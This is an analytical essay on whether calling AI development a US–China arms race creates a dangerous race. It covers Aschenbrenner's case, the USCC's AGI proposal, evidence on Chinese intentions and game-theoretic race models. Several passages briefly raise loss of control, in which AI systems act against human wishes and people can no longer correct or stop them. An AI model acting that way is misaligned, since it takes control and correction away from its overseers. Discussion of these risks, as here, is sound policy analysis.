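# Does framing AI as a US–China arms race make a dangerous race self-fulfilling?

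## The case for racing and the claim that it creates the race

American officials, AI companies and technology writers often describe the development of advanced artificial intelligence as a race between the United States and China that one side will win. Critics say that China is not running this race, but that Americans who act as if it is may push China into it. If they are right, the description is a self-fulfilling prophecy, a term the sociologist Robert Merton introduced in 1948 for an initially false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear that it is failing and all ask for their money at once.

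Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans across nearly all domains. Much of the dispute depends on whether China's leaders are trying to build either.

### Where the framing came from

An early reason to argue for racing came in July 2017, when China's State Council published a plan for "new generation" AI to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The US Congress set up a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States as the leader in AI within a decade. Both documents treated AI as a broadly useful technology that would strengthen a country's economy and armed forces,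 and neither focused on superintelligence.

American writers described much higher stakes in 2024 than before. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a series of essays called Situational Awareness that the survival of the free world depends on who builds superintelligence first. In October Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly and keep advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would use its lead for military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. A month later a congressional advisory commission called for a national project to reach AGI. The White House titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". In May 2026 Anthropic published a paper of scenarios for 2028, and the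 political scientist Jeffrey Ding wrote a reply.

### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner's argument starts with military power. He argues that a country with superintelligence would have, in effect, billions of automated scientists and engineers, and could do decades of weapons research in a few years. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead destroyed Iraq's army, the world's fourth-largest, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a country just as large a military advantage, even enabling it to find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could fire them. Writers on AI call a lead large enough to dominate all rivals a decisive strategic advantage.

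In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects a century of military progress in less than a decade, or at least ten years of ordinary progress per calendar year. At that rate, a lead of two or three years is worth 20 to 30 ordinary years, the same as the lead he gives for the Gulf War. But he also thinks it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, and six months at that rate is worth only about five ordinary years. The stronger claim requires the faster progress of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next.

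Aschenbrenner then argues that China could compete despite American export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Chinese factories can make 7-nanometre chips, the same level as the Nvidia A100, though Huawei's version gives perhaps a third to a half as much performance for the money. He considers this tolerable because making the chips is a small part of the cost of a data centre. He expects electricity and construction to be the main constraints on the largest computing clusters, and in the decade before he wrote, China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. In his view, China lacks the best algorithms, and he guesses that the American advantage there could soon be equivalent to having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he expects Chinese spies to steal those algorithms, and perhaps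 even a finished model, because security at American labs is so poor.

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty between the two governments "fanciful", because a government that takes AI seriously enough to fear it will also see what it stands to lose by coming second. He contrasts AI with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each side thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. Under an agreement to cut weapons to near zero, a small secret programme could overturn the balance, and he thinks an AI treaty would have the same weakness. This argument depends on the claim that mere months could be decisive. If cheating took two or three years to produce a decisive advantage, the other side would have much more time to notice and respond.

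He therefore sees a lead as the main hope, and perhaps the only one. With a two-month lead, the United States would rush through the intelligence explosion for fear of China, but with two years it could use some of the time for safety. For example, it could stop for six months at a critical moment or move much of its computing power to alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend). Once it had clearly won, it would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting rules against the spread of dangerous AI. Much of his case depends on whether governments and companies with a lead would really use it this way.

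Aschenbrenner does not claim that China was already racing to superintelligence in 2024. He wrote that American companies had made a much bigger bet on AI than any Chinese effort. He describes what will happen "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI", and he grants that its leaders might prove incompetent or stifle the technology with regulation, but he advises assuming a full Chinese effort anyway. The case for racing therefore rests on a forecast, possibly a good one, of what China will do. But the events he expects to alert China's leaders include the rise of $10 trillion companies and trillion-dollar computing clusters, and by his own account of who was ahead, most of these would be American. The American build-out would then help bring China into the race, whether or not anyone in Washington called it a race.

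### The Manhattan Project proposal and what became of it

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) turned this kind of reasoning into a formal proposal. One of its members, Michael Kuiken, explained in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report* that Congress created it during the debate over China's entry into the World Trade Organization, to monitor both China and the executive branch. Its recommendations don't bind Congress. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members voted to approve, made its top recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the secretary of defense would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order at the front of the queue. The commissioners defined AGI as systems that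 are at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second half of that definition comes close to describing superintelligence.

In *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the same USCC report, the commissioners argued that the country leading in key technologies, especially those that favour a first mover, will tip the balance of power its way. Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to the other commissioners, gave Axios a more specific reason in February 2025. He said Americans should assume that they may at any time be surprised by how advanced China is, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to tell them. This argument for insurance doesn't require evidence that China is racing, but it does assume that the chance of a Chinese effort stays the same whatever the United States does, which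 the critics deny.

The interviewer also asked Kuiken about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. He replied that there were risks along the way, and that he would rather the American government had the capability than the Chinese. That preference is understandable, but it doesn't address the concern, because neither government would have the capability in any useful sense after a loss of control.

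A year later, the USCC's public *Comprehensive List of the Commission’s 2025 Recommendations* (2025) contained no AGI programme. The commissioners asked instead for a "Quantum First" goal by 2030, and for rules letting Chinese customers rent access to the most powerful exportable chips through the cloud but not buy them. Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025) led with the quantum plan. Recommendation 8, on "advanced technology competition" with China, is classified, so outsiders cannot rule out that it includes the AGI project. In the quantum recommendation, the commissioners still presumed that China is "actively racing" towards code-breaking quantum computers and is probably hiding its best work.

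By 2026 the commission's attention had moved to Chinese products. The USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a staff paper from March, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but is mainly about how open AI models help Chinese manufacturers gather industrial data. The AI chapter of the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, is about China's attempt to control the whole chain of AI production "from wafer to weights". According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), the commissioners want independent security reviews before Americans use Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in sensitive settings such as critical infrastructure. They also want exporters of advanced AI chips to certify that sales to China will not use up manufacturing capacity that the United States needs. The AI proposals in that account do not include an AGI programme.

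### Three things called a race

The commission kept much of the same vocabulary when it moved from one contest to another. Across American documents, "race" refers to at least three things: being first to superintelligence, holding the largest share of the world market, and having the stronger military. Aschenbrenner and the 2024 commission meant superintelligence. The Action Plan leans towards the market. It declares a race for "global dominance" and says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. When the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios summarized the plan for Congress in January 2026, he named three priorities: removing barriers to innovation, energy dominance and exports of American technology, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

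The market contest has grown more prominent since. Williams (2026) warned in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that the American strategy of relying on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese open-weight models with Huawei and ZTE network equipment. American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to pay to remove it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth expressed the military sense of the race most clearly when he said of military AI that "speed wins" and that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

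Different countries could win these contests. A country might sell most of the world's AI with models some months behind the best, or reach superintelligence first with hardly any foreign customers. A policy that helps a country in one contest can also hurt it in the other. Selling American chips to China helps the American share of the market, but it also gives China computing power that it could use in a contest for superintelligence.

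They also differ in how well they withstand the objection that AI has no finish line. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) criticize the Action Plan's comparison with the space race, which had a clear finish in the Moon landing. In AI, they argue, a leader's discoveries soon reach its rivals. OpenAI did not disclose the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, when it released the model in September 2024, but the release alone showed rivals that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. On this view, a leader that moves faster can also speed up its follower. A lasting victory would require using a temporary advantage to conquer the rival or permanently disable it, and Arbel and Tokson think that anyone who means this kind of victory should say so.

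The objection is strong against the market race, since customers readily switch models for a better price. The military case is more mixed, because countries have held leads in stealth aircraft for decades. Arbel and Tokson concede this, but attribute it to manufacturing skill that is harder to copy than software. The objection is weakest against Aschenbrenner. He identifies a finish line, the decisive strategic advantage, and he agrees that knowledge leaks, which is why he wants the labs locked down.

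Arbel and Tokson disagree with Aschenbrenner about the intelligence explosion. They doubt that self-improving AI would give a durable lead, because performance rises by only a fixed amount each time computing power is multiplied by a given factor. But that relationship describes the gains from more computing power with known methods. Aschenbrenner's argument depends on automated researchers finding better methods, and the relationship doesn't show how fast they could do that. Arbel and Tokson's other reason, that hardware and electricity would become the bottleneck, is more damaging to his argument, because he himself expects China to build faster than the US.

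### The charge, in four links

The worry about race talk predates the argument over superintelligence. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, assessed the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. The distinction matters because race talk could do harm even where no race exists, including by starting one. They wrote that the talk also reflected real changes, such as China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI.

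Arbel and Tokson describe how talk of an arms race could start one. Each country sees the other's investment as aggressive and invests more in response, and each round adds to the evidence that the race is real. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make a rival feel less safe and respond in kind. The argument that such talk creates the race has four causal steps.

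1. Americans in power believe that China is racing to build superintelligence first, and the belief was false when they formed it.
2. Because of that belief, the United States adopts policies that it would not otherwise have adopted.
3. Because of those policies, China enters a race for superintelligence that it would otherwise have stayed out of, or runs it harder.
4. In the contest that follows, both countries give up safety measures that they would otherwise have kept.

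The claim that the framing creates a dangerous race requires all four links to hold. If each link has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is about 40%. Even if a link fails, some dangers remain. If China had been racing all along, the framing would not have created the race, but the race might be just as unsafe.

The first link concerns superintelligence because the belief in a market race was never false, since China announced its ambitions in 2017. The link can be tested against Chinese budgets, plans and allocations of computing power. A large state programme aimed at AGI, begun before the American policies, would refute it. Money and orders directed at putting AI to use in factories and hospitals would support it. In *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*, the China analyst Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers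 are pursuing this kind of adoption, not AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress. Public evidence of this sort cannot rule out a secret programme, as Kuiken pointed out.

Speeches are weak evidence that the race framing changed what the United States did, because a politician or company that wants lighter regulation anyway has reason to mention China. Better evidence would be a decision that changed when officials' view of China changed, or one that required its supporters to give up something they wanted. If American companies would have built the same models and data centres for profit, and the government would have let them, the framing had little effect.

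The Chinese response is harder to establish. Chinese documents that cite American policy as a reason for a new effort, and a shift in spending soon after, would be evidence that the policy prompted it. The case would be weaker if the effort began earlier, or if Beijing responded with something other than a drive for superintelligence, such as more domestic chip factories. Situational Awareness also implies that China's leaders may react to the power of American models rather than to American policy or talk, in which case restraint in Washington would have made little difference.

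Strong evidence that the race framing reduces safety would be developers skipping tests, or governments dropping rules, because of the foreign rival. Hegseth's remark about imperfect alignment is some evidence of this on the American side, but it states a priority and doesn't show that a safeguard was abandoned. The link would be weaker if either country adopted new safety rules during the same years, or if companies seemed to cut corners mainly to beat domestic competitors, since OpenAI and Anthropic would still be rivals if China had no AI industry.

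## Whether China is racing to superintelligence

The charge that the arms-race framing is self-fulfilling starts with the claim that Americans falsely believe China is racing to superintelligence. That claim is about China's intentions, which are separate from its ability to build such a system, although American writers often treat a good Chinese model as a sign that China is racing. Capability matters mainly for forecasting whether a race will happen, because a country only months behind could join one soon after deciding to.

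### The evidence behind the American belief

When the USCC called for its AGI programme in November 2024, one of its commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely found no evidence for this claim in the commission's report. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he writes that the report has 793 pages and 344 endnotes but mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending that the United States race to build it. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment.

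Lovely argues that the commissioners would have published solid evidence that China is racing if they had any, though he doesn't claim that China is definitely not racing. His inference is fair but not conclusive, since the commission may know things it cannot publish.

He compares the episode to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when defence officials and hawkish politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The warning helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large military build-up. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles, while the Americans had dozens. The comparison shows that officials can badly overestimate a rival. But Helberg's claim was about a goal, which is harder for spies and satellites to verify than a number of missiles, because a photograph of a data centre doesn't show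 what its owners hope to build in it.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who co-wrote the 2018 paper on race rhetoric, goes further than Lovely. In his essay "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), he argues that the race story began as a fiction and largely remains one. He concludes that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). He also writes that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies (quoted in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

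Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that many of the people who promote the story profit from it. That is a reason to check their claims, but it doesn't make them false. He thinks it plausible that AI could one day let whoever is ahead keep their advantage indefinitely, so his main dispute with Aschenbrenner is over what China is doing.

### What the Chinese government is paying for

China's 2017 plan set a target of an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, which Lovely puts at about $190 billion in today's dollars. He compares this with a commercial forecast for 2030 of $155 billion for the Chinese market and $827 billion for the world market. The planners wanted a large industry, but not one on the scale that people who expect AGI imagine. But they wrote the plan five years before ChatGPT, so it is poor evidence of what China's leaders wanted in 2024.

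The newer plans are better evidence. The government's main blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It resembles the 2015 Internet+ initiative and is meant to spread AI applications through industry, lift the economy and help with the country's demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, does mention AGI: China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term is closer to "general-purpose AI" and sounds less momentous than the English one. The line still shows that AGI has entered national planning, as a research subject with no preferred method.

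How China allocates computing power is better evidence of its aims than the wording it uses. Training the most advanced models takes many chips in one project, and China is short of advanced chips. A government that cared above all about being first would probably concentrate them in one or two efforts. Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke write that the government has instead tried to get more computing power and data to small and medium-sized firms as well as large ones. They see no sign of a big investment in a Manhattan-type project.

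The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 was a partial test of Aschenbrenner's prediction that China's leaders would "wake up", because it showed them that a Chinese company could build a reasoning model soon after OpenAI. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the government then put more emphasis on AI as a source of economic growth, encouraged its wider use at home and kept pursuing self-sufficiency in everything from chips to models. Chinese officials and experts also began to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks. Self-sufficiency would help in a race for superintelligence, but a country under export controls would want it anyway.

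These accounts are less independent than they look. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote one, co-wrote another, and co-wrote the paper that much of the Transformer article is based on. A report from the physicist Steve Hsu is useful because he had long predicted that China would overtake the West. According to the writer Gwern Branwen's summary, in a comment that Lovely reprinted, the investors, officials and researchers Hsu heard from in China in 2024 had no interest in an AI arms race. They had a "quiet confidence" that China could catch up a few years after any breakthrough and win on cost. This evidence is second-hand and covers one round of meetings, but it is consistent with the pattern of spending.

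### What Chinese scientists and safety researchers think

The dominant view in Washington and Silicon Valley is that companies can reach AGI by training language models with ever more computing power. Chinese scientists disagree more among themselves. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that this method will work. Zhu and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award (computer science's highest prize), argue that a true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say most of the influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is close and think today's methods are promising but probably not enough to reach it.

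Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, gives a more practical reason. Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less capital, so she thinks betting everything on scale would make little sense for them. Spreading AI through the economy makes better use of what China has, including strong industry and plentiful data from particular sectors. If she is right, some of China's restraint comes from scarcity and could weaken if chips became plentiful.

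The 2024 edition of Concordia's *The State of AI Safety in China* counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety and identified 11 key research groups (the latest edition came out in July 2026). An earlier issue of Concordia's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covered a report by researchers at a major state-affiliated think tank. They accepted that AGI could bring a loss of control, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because they thought it unlikely to happen soon. People who believed they were in a race to AGI would be unlikely to give that reason. But by September 2026, the newsletter was reporting that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control as a risk.

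Growing concern of this kind is probably good for safety, but it is ambiguous evidence about whether China is racing. Officials who take AI seriously enough to fear it may also fear coming second, as Aschenbrenner argued.

Concordia concludes that the two countries have room to cooperate. Ng says the race framing "crowds out room for more meaningful policy and engagement". Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in 2025 that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields, though AI Safety in China noted that the American side did not acknowledge discussing AI. Concordia's analysts thought Xi might want to continue official talks. By May 2026 the two governments had launched an AI dialogue.

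The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its leaders include Yao, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the State Council adviser Xue Lan, but AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes its resources as limited.

Chinese scientists who urge caution and company founders who want to build AGI do not speak for the Communist Party, and it is uncertain how much they can influence policy. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that the Party's political goals constrain what individual scientists and companies can do, and that parts of the official idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

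### Signs that point the other way

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to reach AGI, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba and Meta among the established companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. Transformer counters that Chinese companies spend far less. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, including from its stock-market listing, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a small company, and Alibaba can fund AI from its other businesses.

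Critics often reply that companies' ambitions are not the state's. This is true, but it applies to both countries. The United States had no state AGI programme in 2024 either, and its race was also between companies. The clearest differences that year were in scale and in what officials said. An American commission had publicly called for a race to AGI, and no comparable Chinese body had.

Amadori and colleagues cite two pieces of evidence that involve the state directly, a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI and robotics and reports that China had warned its AI leaders not to travel to the United States. They attribute the investment to the government, but their source is an announcement by the Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank. Funding for AI and robotics in general also fits an effort to spread applications better than a race to AGI. The travel warning suggests that officials regard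 what these people know as a national secret.

Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, but they conclude that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. This is partly because they do not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. That reason may be getting weaker, since China has new export controls on AI. Concordia's newsletter analysed them at the end of October 2026, though its writers did not expect them to end the release of open-weight models. Giving models away makes more sense for a follower that wants foreign users than for a government that wants sole possession of a decisive technology.

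Researchers at CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology, agree that American companies have focused too narrowly on large language models. But they object to commentators who contrast an America fixated on AGI with a practical China. They think China is ahead in spreading AI through society and has not given up on AGI.

A Chinese Manhattan Project could be secret, as the original was. But a large programme would be hard to hide, because it would need huge numbers of scarce chips and a lot of electricity, and other Chinese companies would notice the missing chips. A small programme, or a decision to take over existing data centres next year, would leave almost no trace. The public record is good evidence that China had no crash programme in 2024, when the USCC made its recommendation, so the belief that China was racing to superintelligence was probably false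 then. It is weaker evidence for late 2026, now that AGI is in the Five-Year Plan and more Chinese companies say they are pursuing it.

### How capable China is

Jeffrey Ding thinks Americans also misjudge China's strength, because they look at who invents new technology and neglect who puts it to use. He calls strong invention with weak adoption a diffusion deficit. He argues that the Soviet Union had one after the Second World War, and that analysts who looked mainly at its inventions overrated it.

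In his USCC testimony, *China’s Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies*, Ding (2023) sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into two groups, innovation and diffusion. The innovation indicators included the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three companies. The diffusion indicators included the links between universities and businesses. He then averaged each country's world rankings on the indicators in each group.

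| | Average rank, innovation | Average rank, diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| China | 13.8 | 47.2 |
| United States | 11.9 | 26.9 |

China ranked almost level with the United States at innovation but about 20 places behind it at diffusion. Both countries ranked lower at diffusion than at innovation, China by 33 places and the United States by 15. Ding found a similar weakness in China's AI education. Only 29 Chinese universities employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 American ones. In 2026 he added that Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate.

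Ding's figures seem to conflict with CSET's view that China is ahead in spreading AI, perhaps partly because the two concern different things. His index data are from 2020 and mostly cover businesses' general ability to absorb technology, and he accepts that China is very good at some large-scale deployments, such as mobile payments. The AI+ Initiative could also be an attempt to fix the weakness he describes.

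The larger problem is that it is unclear how far any of this applies to superintelligence. Ding told the commission that his argument was about long-run economic growth, and that measures of innovation may deserve priority when assessing military power. A country could struggle to get cloud software into its factories and still have one laboratory that builds a superintelligent system.

The evidence on frontier models has changed a great deal since 2023. In June of that year, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Ding argued in "The Illusion of China's AI Prowess", published in Foreign Affairs, that Chinese language models were well behind American ones and that the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead. That was a reasonable reading before R1 but is now mainly of historical interest. According to Blockport's *US-China AI Gap Narrows; Safety Benchmarks Lag* (2026), Stanford's AI Index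 put the best American model only 2.7% ahead in its performance rankings in March 2026. The index counted 50 top-tier American models and 30 Chinese ones released in 2025.

At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. However, a difference in scores doesn't convert neatly into time, and public rankings leave out unreleased models. An analyst at the Lowy Institute says the gap sometimes narrows a bit and sometimes widens a bit, and expects Chinese labs to follow closely if American labs reach superintelligence.

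### Ding's reply to Anthropic

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic warned that if China caught up, authoritarian governments could come to lead in AI, and that a military could field a new AI capability in "weeks, not years". Ding objected in his ChinAI newsletter, in *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, that the deadline keeps moving. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans in 2026 or 2027, but the new paper looked to 2028. More importantly, Ding thinks the effects of such a system would arrive slowly. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, and all of them took a long time to spread. Electricity took decades to change armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics.

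Ding responds to the objection that AI may be different because it can help build itself. He points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers made a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up bad AI output, and they had to reorganize their jobs around supervising the AI agents. He argues that if three people had to adjust that much, an economy or an army will have to adjust far more.

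Whether export controls make sense depends partly on how soon AI could decide the balance of power. The controls slow China now, but they may also push it to build its own advanced chips. If AI decides the balance of power within two years, the delay could be worth that risk. If it takes ten years or longer, Ding argues, the delay helps less and pushing China to make its own chips does more harm.

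One reader, who had learned a lot from Ding's book, commented under the post that Ding doesn't take seriously the possibility that AI could improve massively in a short time, and mentions self-improving AI only in passing. This is a good objection, because Ding's historical cases are technologies that had to reach thousands of firms before they changed the balance of power, while AI that speeds up AI research only has to spread within a few laboratories, where the staff are eager to use it. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this speedup may already be visible, because AI agents now do so much of the engineering.

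Before a country could use superintelligence to defeat anyone, it would still have to manufacture weapons, test them and train its military, and Ding's evidence also applies to those steps. He has a strong case that this would take longer than "weeks", but a much weaker case that one country's AI couldn't pull far ahead of the other's.

### A follower that could start racing

Hsu reported a Chinese attitude of letting the Americans go first and catching up later. That works only while catching up remains possible. If China's leaders came to believe that a lead of a few months could be permanent, waiting would look reckless. They would start with models close to the frontier, ample electricity and companies that already want AGI, but their main shortage would be chips.

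Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the American story of an AI race becomes widely accepted. Aschenbrenner's case was a forecast, so the critics can be right that China was not racing in 2024 and he can still be right that it will race later. This may not hold if Beijing's decision depends on what Washington does first.

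## How expecting a race can start one, and what makes it unsafe

### When belief matters

A government's decision to race can depend on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the United States and China each choose to race to superintelligence or to hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The table gives one country's payoffs in made-up numbers, where higher is better. The other country's payoffs mirror them.

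| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game: each side prefers joint restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1. Holding back is better only if p is above one half. A president who sees a 60% chance that China will hold back should hold back too. If advisers wrongly persuade the president that the chance is 40%, racing will look better. China's leaders then have good reason to race as well, and the advisers' warning comes true.

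If the payoff for racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing is worth 5p + (1 − p), or 4p + 1, which is always one more than holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1, though both would get 4 if they held back, and claims about China's intentions don't change that result. So whether the framing can create the race depends on how much a country would gain by racing alone.

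In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper from the think tank RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) generalized the condition. In their model, two countries each develop AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects safety. The country that develops AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the extra risk of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of being first.

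A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is more than c, the harm from the shared risk, and in an assurance game if it is less. For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, the gain is 2, so the game depends on whether c is more than 2. Despite their paper's title, Abraham and colleagues do not claim to know which game the two countries are playing.

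In their model, a country should hold back only if the probability that its rival will also hold back is greater than the gain from accelerating divided by the harm from AGI. With a gain of 2 and a harm of 4, that threshold is one half. With a harm of 10, it is one fifth, so leaders who fear AGI more can hold back with less trust in their rival. But a country that is sure its rival will accelerate always does better to accelerate too, because the rival has already created the risk. Abraham and colleagues point out that this could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one, or if coming second had advantages.

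They also let the countries choose repeatedly until one of them builds AGI. Restraint is then easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and slower development brings greater benefits in the meantime. A belief that AGI is very close can therefore undermine restraint, even if nobody has false beliefs about China. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) extended a game of this kind to risks that accumulate, such as misuse and misalignment, and concluded that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

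*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, proposes a formula for how likely losing control of superintelligence must be before the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma. If losing control would be as bad as winning the race would be good, the chance must exceed 50%. If it would be nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10%, and if it would be 99 times as bad, to 1%. The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be for the rival to win.

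Fear of the rival still matters because it raises how much a country must trust its rival before holding back. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20%, losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and two racing countries are equally likely to win. If a rival's victory is as bad as one's own would be good, then in the essay's model, holding back is worthwhile if the rival is more than 44% likely to do the same. If a rival's victory is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 71%. So race framing can push a country towards racing by making its rival look more likely to race, or by making the rival's victory look worse. Only the first requires a mistake about China's plans. Someone who accurately judges what a world dominated by the Chinese Communist Party would be like may need a great deal of reassurance before holding back.

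### Why a narrow lead is dangerous

These games treat racing as a yes-or-no choice, but racers can also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

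A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If its rival succeeds, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds the rival winning. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Any more caution would tempt the rival to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4. To overtake, the rival would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.2, for an expected payoff of about 0.2. It gains nothing by doing so, because letting the leader win gives it a 40% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, an expected payoff of 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6 instead, the rival could win with a safety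 level just under 0.4. Its expected payoff would then be about 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it let the leader win, so it would overtake.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

In the model, doubling enmity halves the leader's safety and doubling the lead restores it, so a policy that doubles both leaves the leader no safer than before. Hawks such as Aschenbrenner focus on widening America's lead, while critics of the race framing focus on reducing enmity. Either change makes the leader safer in the model, but there is reason to check each policy for its effect on the other quantity.

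The formula uses the lead over the closest competitor, which for an American company may well be another American company. In that case, slowing China down would not improve the leader's safety unless Washington also restrained competition at home. Armstrong and colleagues found that adding teams makes the race more dangerous when every team knows everyone's capabilities.

More surprisingly, they found that disaster can become more likely when teams know more about capabilities. With two teams, an enmity of 1 and capabilities that vary over a range twice as wide as the safety scale, their formulas give no chance of disaster if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The chance is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know everything. A leader who knows that a rival is just behind has a reason to cut safety. But when enmity is low and capability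 matters little compared with risk-taking, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own.

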